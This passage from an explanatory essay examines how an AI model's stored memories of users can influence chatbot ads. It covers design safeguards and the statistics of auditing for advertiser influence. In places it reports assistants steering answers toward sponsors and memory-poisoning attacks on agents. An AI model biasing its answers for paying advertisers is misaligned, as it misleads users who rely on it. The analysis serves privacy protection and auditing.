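The first is answer independence. A language model can answer the same question in different ways, so the promise concerns how often each answer comes up:

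P(answer | question, memory, advertisers) = P(answer | question, memory, no advertisers).

P stands for probability and the bar means "given". Memory appears on both sides because the promise allows personal answers. An assistant that remembers the woman's credit cards may warn her against borrowing, as long as it would give that warning just as often if no lender advertised.

The second promise, memory separation, means that the choice of ad depends on the current request and not on anything the company has stored about the user:

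P(ad | request, her memory) = P(ad | request, anyone else's memory).

If the woman asks for seven cheap dinners, she should get the same mix of ads as a stranger who typed the same words.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT keeps answer independence but not memory separation when both of its ad switches are on. By contrast, the booking-site chatbot in the flight test had no stored record of its customers but often favoured its sponsors. A company that points out that its answers are unbiased therefore hasn't addressed a complaint about using memory to choose a loan ad.

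### How memory reaches an ad through the answer

Withholding memories from the ad system does not keep memory apart from advertising if that system can read the assistant's answers, because memory has already shaped them. OpenAI includes "personalized model responses" among the signals it may use when personalised ads are on.

The auction proposed in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* shows how this could work. The model writes its answer first. Advertisers never see the conversation and bid in advance on broad "genres" such as food or insurance. The platform then reads the finished answer and estimates how likely each genre is to fit the text at a particular point. It scores each advertiser by multiplying the advertiser's bid for each genre by that probability and adding up the results.

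Suppose a meal-kit company bids 2 cents a view for food and a lender bids 5 cents for personal finance. The platform scores each ad by multiplying its bid by the percentage of the answer it classifies under that topic. Without memory, the assistant's answer about dinners discusses only cooking, and the platform classifies it as 95% food and 5% finance. The meal kit scores 1.9 and the lender 0.25. With memory, the assistant introduces the recipes as meals for somebody paying off two credit cards. The platform now classifies the answer as 60% food and 40% finance, so the meal kit scores 1.2 and the lender 2.0. If the platform's rules allow loan ads beside recipes, the lender wins. An engineer who checked the ad system's inputs would find no memory entry, because the information about the user's debt reached the system through the answer.

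An assistant's answer can reveal what it remembers about a user, such as their debts, without mentioning it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed that an outsider can work out what an agent has retained about its user from the choices it makes in ordinary tasks. For example, if the agent keeps choosing vegetarian food when nobody has specified a diet, the user is probably vegetarian. The method recovered hidden information in benchmark tests and from three commercial memory services. Filtering the agent's replies still let a good deal of information through, and stricter controls made its personalised help less useful.

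Li and colleagues studied a deliberate attacker, but an ad system tuned for clicks might learn similar patterns without anyone intending it. For example, if the assistant tends to suggest lentils and own-brand tins to people in debt, the ad system could learn that users who get such answers are more likely to click on loan ads.

Remembered details can also appear in other text. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use them to word its web searches, so the pages it finds can reflect them. *Penny for Your Prompts* found trackers collecting chat titles, which can also reflect remembered details. The user's next message can repeat what the assistant remembered, as when the woman replies that she needs to keep back $80 for the card payment.

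A company could close most of this gap by letting the ad system read only what the user typed. It would lose some good matches, such as the meal-kit ad below the answer about building muscle. Alternatively, the model could write a second answer without using memory, and only the ad system would see that answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a related technique, in which software identifies the messages that influenced a reply and generates the reply again from those alone. The paper reports that the new reply is about as useful and can carry fewer restrictions. Writing two answers would roughly double the cost of every reply that might carry an ad, and the method weakens once the user responds to the personalised version.

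### From settings to separate programs

The table lists six designs, roughly from weakest to strongest. The order is imperfect because some designs hide memory from the company but still let it influence the ad.

| Design | Input to the ad system | Output | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings switch | Current conversation, plus memory if the switch is on | Contextual or personalised ad | Less relevant ads for those who switch off | The company misapplies or redefines the setting |
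| Separate systems | Whatever the company sends | Ad placed after or between finished text | A second system to run | Both systems can read the same memories |
| Purpose tags | Only entries tagged for advertising | Ad based on permitted entries | Sorting every entry | Text written from an entry loses its tag |
| Information-flow control | Only text whose labels allow advertising | Ad, or a blocked request | Labels spread to harmless text | Somebody removes a label wrongly |
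| Matching on the device or in sealed hardware | Memory and a list of possible ads | Ad the company need not know about | Less computing power, or special hardware | Memory still chooses the ad, and clicks reveal it |
| Memory held by the user or a third party | Facts sent with each request | Ad based on that request | Effort for the user | The company keeps what it receives |

ChatGPT's "Past chats and memory" switch covers everything at once, so a user cannot let the ad system use her taste in food but not her debts. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, a 2025 study of how people view assistants' memories, found strong demand for finer control and more openness at every stage, from collection to deletion.

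*ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how OpenAI's European privacy policy separates personalised ads from generic ones. Personalised ads may use earlier chats and require consent. Generic ads use the context of the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device, and OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interest" to show them. The policy gives regulators a definite rule to enforce, but users still cannot see whether the software complies. "The context of the current chat" could also include a personalised answer, depending on how OpenAI interprets the phrase.

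Separating the ad system from the model does more to keep answers independent of advertisers than to keep memory apart from advertising. In the genre auction, the model finishes its answer before any advertiser can win a place in it, and the platform inserts ads without rewriting a sentence. The platform can also check the wording of every ad in advance. The auction is fast, taking about 1.25 seconds on a laptop for 100,000 advertisers and 100 possible places. But two programs can run separately and still read the same database of memories, as ChatGPT's do when personalised ads are on. An inserted ad also becomes part of the conversation, so the model may read it before writing its next answer unless the software removes it.

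### Tagging memories by purpose

A company can attach permitted uses to each memory. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) sets out a formal rule under which software may read an item only if the item is not too sensitive, the requester is on its access list, the item's scope matches the agent's, and the purpose of the request is allowed. The entry about the woman's cards could permit "answering questions" and omit "choosing ads". The assistant could then read it, and the ad system's request would fail.

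Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested a similar idea, although their aim was to stop memories from distorting answers. For each question, one model described the retrieved memories, for example as a current preference or an unverified claim, and fixed code then decided which ones the answering model could see. One version judged whole entries, while the other split them into parts, so that "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" became a preference and a factual claim. An entry saying that the woman cooks cheaply because she is paying off two cards could be split in the same way, so that the answering model would see that she cooks cheaply but not that she is in debt.

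On 1,200 test questions, failures fell by 6.7 percentage points when the software judged whole entries and by 8.8 when it split them. In separate tests, memories from one part of a user's life carried over into another up to 29.5 points less often, though one of the four models showed no clear improvement. The filters also removed useful information. The software failed to apply a preference it should have used 7.6 points more often when it judged whole entries and 5.3 points more often when it split them.

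Their results also suggest that withholding a memory works much better than telling a model how to use it. When a stored claim contradicted the evidence in front of the model, the claim misled it in 91.7% of cases. Sorting memories under headings that explained their permitted uses lowered this only to between 82% and 85%. With no memory in the input, the figure was zero. If a company gives an ad-writing model the woman's debts with a note not to use them, the note will probably do little to keep them from influencing the ad.

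Tags control who can open an entry, but not what happens to it afterwards. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own purpose checks, which justify a particular action but do not prove that every later use of the data complies. If the assistant mentions the user's debts in an answer about dinners, the tag on the debt entry does not carry over to that answer.

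### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control can, in principle, close the indirect leak by giving every piece of derived data the restrictions of its sources. If the debt entry may not be used for advertising, neither may any answer written from it, and the software blocks the ad system from reading that answer.

Meta already runs such a system, called Policy Zones, across much of its data processing. It previously checked access to each dataset separately, which Meta (2024) found too laborious because staff had to keep auditing so many of them. Policy Zones instead examines what each job reads and writes. According to Meta (2025), it covers millions of datasets and tens of millions of data flows a day. When a job trains an AI model on labelled data, both the job and the finished model take on the label. For example, a spam filter trained on information about people's messages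 is subject to the same limits as that information.

This is good evidence that a very large company can automatically limit data to permitted purposes, but it does not show that those purposes protect users. Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads, and such a system will allow advertising wherever the company has permitted it.

Labels are harder to use inside a language model because it mixes its whole input, whereas a database query shows which columns went into a result. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that software must currently assume that a model's output carries the labels of everything in its input. If an assistant puts its summary of the woman into every prompt, the ad system isn't allowed to use any of the answers, even a recipe that didn't draw on the summary. The woman loses nothing, but the company can no longer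 match ads to answers, so it has a reason to loosen the rule.

Meta calls the same problem "label creep" and lets engineers stop a label from spreading once the data are no longer sensitive. Someone has to judge whether "interested in cheap dinners" is still sensitive when the system derived it from a record of debt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes graded labels that estimate how much each input contributed to an output. A company would still have to decide how much debt-related information an ad system may receive before the software blocks the transfer.

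Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built an agent that keeps labels on what it stores from one request to the next. Its planning model sees only a description of each stored item, and the software restores the item's label when it retrieves the contents. In tests over several requests, attacks that planted harmful material succeeded 0.2% of the time. But the agent completed 35.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 62.5%.

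That is a large loss, but most of it came from rules against letting untrusted web pages and documents influence important actions. Keeping memories away from ads needs only the rules about confidentiality, so the loss might be much smaller. Girrens and Wang did not test advertising. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) points out that other work on agents has mostly neglected memory, either trusting whatever an agent has stored or leaving memory outside the system of labels.

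### Matching ads where the company cannot look

A company can also let the user's own device choose the ad. Google built a system for this, called Protected Audience, into its Chrome browser. The browser kept a list of the user's interests and periodically fetched ads that might suit them. When she opened a page, the browser requested an ad from Google's servers without sending her interests. The servers returned the best general ad, and the browser then ran its own auction between that ad and the ones it had already fetched, according to a Google help page.

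In October 2025 Google decided to abandon it. Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* cites low adoption and industry doubts about how valuable such tools would be. Advertisers had little reason to switch while the older tracking methods still worked.

More recent research suggests that the computing is manageable. *PriCoRec* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits the choice of an ad between a company's servers and the user's device. The servers cut 1,000 candidates to 100 without using sensitive details such as age and gender. A small model on the device then uses those details to rank the 100. On data from the shopping site Taobao, the whole process took 10.3 milliseconds, compared with 11.6 when the servers did everything. On another dataset it was slightly slower, at 5.1 milliseconds compared with 4.9.

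Storage is a tighter constraint. A 7.7-megabyte model on the device ranked the clicked ad first in 4.5% of cases, and a 29.4-megabyte model did so in 7.5%. Liu and colleagues have not measured how much accuracy a company would lose by using on-device models instead of running everything on its servers. They used records of past clicks on shopping sites and did not test an assistant's written memories.

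But the woman would still see the loan ad, because her phone would choose it based on her debts, even if the company never learned about them. Matching on the device protects her privacy more than it protects her from targeting, and it violates memory separation as defined above.

It does not fully protect her privacy either, because advertisers want to know which ads worked. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) proves that any ad system that is even minimally useful to advertisers must reveal something about its audience. In one of its examples, a meal-kit company shows busy people two ads, one with a toddler and one without. If the ad with the toddler does better, the company learns that many of these people are parents, even though it receives only totals. It can then run another test on busy parents, and so on. Adding random noise to the totals hides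 individuals but not facts about the group.

A lender could do the same with the ads "Behind on your cards?" and "Planning a holiday?". If the woman clicks the ad about cards, the lender also learns that her phone selected it as relevant to her. Even without a click, anyone who can watch her screen may learn a lot about her from the ads. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that language models could reconstruct people's private characteristics from the ads they had been shown over short periods.

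*Dual Protection Ring* (2025) addresses the narrower problem that a server can learn about a user from the ads her device requests. It combines a profile stored on the phone with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an item without the server learning which one. The researchers built a prototype for Android but left a detailed study of its speed and data use for later.

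Language models as capable as ChatGPT's are too large for most phones, so a private assistant may need sealed hardware, a protected part of a server's processor that even the server's owner cannot read. Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, compares combining chat data with advertising to "someone paying your therapist to convince you to buy something". He has built a chatbot called Confer that encrypts messages on the user's device and processes them only inside sealed hardware, according to Dataconomy (2026). The encryption key stays on the device, and people with the necessary skills can check which code the server is running, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation explains.

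A company could run its ad auction in such hardware too. Users could then verify which program was choosing their ads, but they would have to read the program, or trust someone who had, to know what it did. The program could still match loans to people in debt, and the hardware would prove only that the matching was done in private.

### Memory that the company does not hold

The user could instead keep her history on her own device or with another firm, and send the assistant only the facts each question requires. A request for dinner ideas might include her nut allergy but not her debts. The assistant's company would not have her history to search, and she could move to a rival without starting again.

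When she asks about rent, though, her device would have to include information about her debts in the request, and a contextual ad system could read it like anything else she had typed. User-held memory therefore works only if the company bars its ad systems from using the attached facts, which requires one of the tagging or labelling systems above. The company also has to delete those facts afterwards, or it will gradually rebuild its own record of her.

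If another firm holds the memories, it could also profit from them, though a firm paid by users would have less reason to do so than one paid by advertisers. Whichever firm holds them would also need access to every assistant a person used, and companies that benefit when memories are hard to move have little reason to give it that access.

### Clicks and sales that come back

Advertising creates new records about users even when the assistant's memory is kept apart from it. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (2026), the security researcher Buchodi traced how OpenAI's measurement code does this. While somebody is using ChatGPT, ChatGPT gives the browser a random identifier and a signed message linking that identifier to the account. When the same browser visits an advertiser's site that carries the code, the code sends the identifier back to OpenAI with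 details of the page, such as a product or a purchase.

Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and found the code on 1,029 web addresses belonging to 936 advertiser accounts. The captured message recorded that the user had allowed analytics, so the cookie setting appears to matter. Any matching of purchases to accounts would happen on OpenAI's servers, where outsiders cannot observe it. A company in this position could keep every chat out of its ad system and still remember that the woman had visited three lenders, so separating memory from advertising does little unless it also covers records of what users do on other websites.

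Clicks and sales can also train the ad system. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes an ad agent used in Microsoft's Copilot that decides when to show ads and which ones. The developers turn its successful runs into training examples for the agent and its search tools. In a 20-day test on real users, revenue per thousand views rose by 22% and the share of occasions with an ad rose by 74%. This training improves the choice of ads and is compatible with answer independence as long as the data stay within the ad system.

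If the same data helped train the model that writes the answers, the definition would be misleading. Suppose a model would have suggested borrowing in 20% of conversations about rent, but training on clicks has raised this to 25%. An auditor who compares its answers with ads switched on and off will find 25% in both cases, because the preference is now part of the model and doesn't depend on who is paying today. The test detects no influence, although advertising has raised the rate by five percentage points.

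The comparison therefore needs a model that has never been trained on data about clicks or sales. A company could keep such a model by barring that data from the chat model's training, and it could enforce the ban with labels like Meta's. But the labels could not stop managers from comparing the revenue of several versions and releasing the most profitable one.

### How many conversations a test needs

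Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in a way that an experiment can measure:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c).

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as a question about rent. π is the commercial intervention, and ∅ means there is none. "Do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of comparing conversations that happened to have ads with ones that did not. Those conversations would differ even if the ads had no effect, since people see more ads when they are shopping.

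To test answer independence, a company would randomly assign conversations to run with or without advertisers present, using the same memories and questions in both groups. If the assistant recommended a particular lender in 22% of conversations with advertisers and 20% without, the advertisers' influence would be 2 percentage points.

Chance alone could easily produce that gap in a small test. A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed in each group:

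n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The two rates are p₀ and p₁. The 7.84 comes from two customary choices: a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 20% to 22%, the sum in brackets is 0.16 + 0.1716, and n is about 6,500. For a rise from 20% to 30%, n is about 290. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed.

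A reassuring result from a small test is therefore weak evidence. A test with 290 conversations per group would detect a real rise from 20% to 22% only about 9% of the time. Such a rise would still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, because it would add two recommendations per hundred relevant conversations.

Steering is much harder to detect when it affects only a few users. Suppose payment raises the rate from 20% to 30%, but only for the 2% of users whose memories suggest that they never compare prices. The average rises to 20.2%, and detecting that increase would take about 630,000 conversations per group. An auditor who suspected which users were affected could test accounts with similar memories and would again need about 290 conversations per group.

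That gives auditors a reason to test many kinds of user, but each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. If there is no influence, about one in 20 tests at the 5% level will still appear to find some. Auditors should choose their main tests in advance and repeat any surprising result with new conversations. They also need to measure more than product names. For the woman, the important outcome may be whether the answer mentions a payment plan with her landlord.

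### What outsiders can and cannot test

Outside auditors can test reasonably well whether an assistant keeps memory apart from advertising. They could create pairs of accounts and use them identically, except for mentioning credit card debt on one in March and a hobby on the other. Months later, they would ask for cheap dinners on both accounts and compare the ads.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to audit personalization by experiment. The researchers had AI agents run 1,120 accounts on the social network X, using 14 personalities. Accounts with the same personality followed the same instructions and differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see. Averaged over all the accounts, these details made little difference to what X showed. They did matter for particular personalities,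 sometimes in opposite directions, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed these effects.

Lurie and colleagues, however, found only about one ad for every 35 ChatGPT conversations. At that rate, collecting 290 ads per group would take roughly 10,000 conversations per group. Questions about shopping would produce ads faster, but would reveal less about which ads appear beside more personal requests.

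Even a clear difference in the ads would not show whether the ad system used the memory itself or only an answer based on it. Someone inside the company could test this by giving the ad system the March debts together with an answer written without them. If the ads stayed the same, the ad system was not using the memory directly. Replacing that answer with the personalised one would then measure how much the memory affects the ads through the answer. An outsider sees only the combined effect, because ChatGPT both selects the memories and writes the answer.

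Answer independence is harder to test from outside because an auditor cannot rerun the same conversation with all advertisers removed. Comparing ChatGPT's free and paid plans is a poor substitute because the plans may differ in models, memory and limits as well as ads. Comparing countries before and after ads arrive is also a poor test if OpenAI updates the model in the meantime.

Auditors could buy ads, as 404 Media did. They might advertise a real small business in randomly chosen weeks and check whether ChatGPT recommended it more often in those weeks. This would be a real experiment, but it would only test the influence of one small advertiser. A lender that spends millions might get different treatment, and the experiment would not detect a benefit to lenders in general.

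Without the company's cooperation, outsiders cannot see which data trained the chat model, which versions the company rejected, or what its ad system read before choosing an ad. They also cannot confirm which memories influenced an answer, since ChatGPT's list of sources may be incomplete. A company could let an independent auditor use its servers to run the comparisons that outsiders cannot, without releasing the model or anyone's chats. The auditor would have to choose the questions, because the company could leave some out, such as those about loans.
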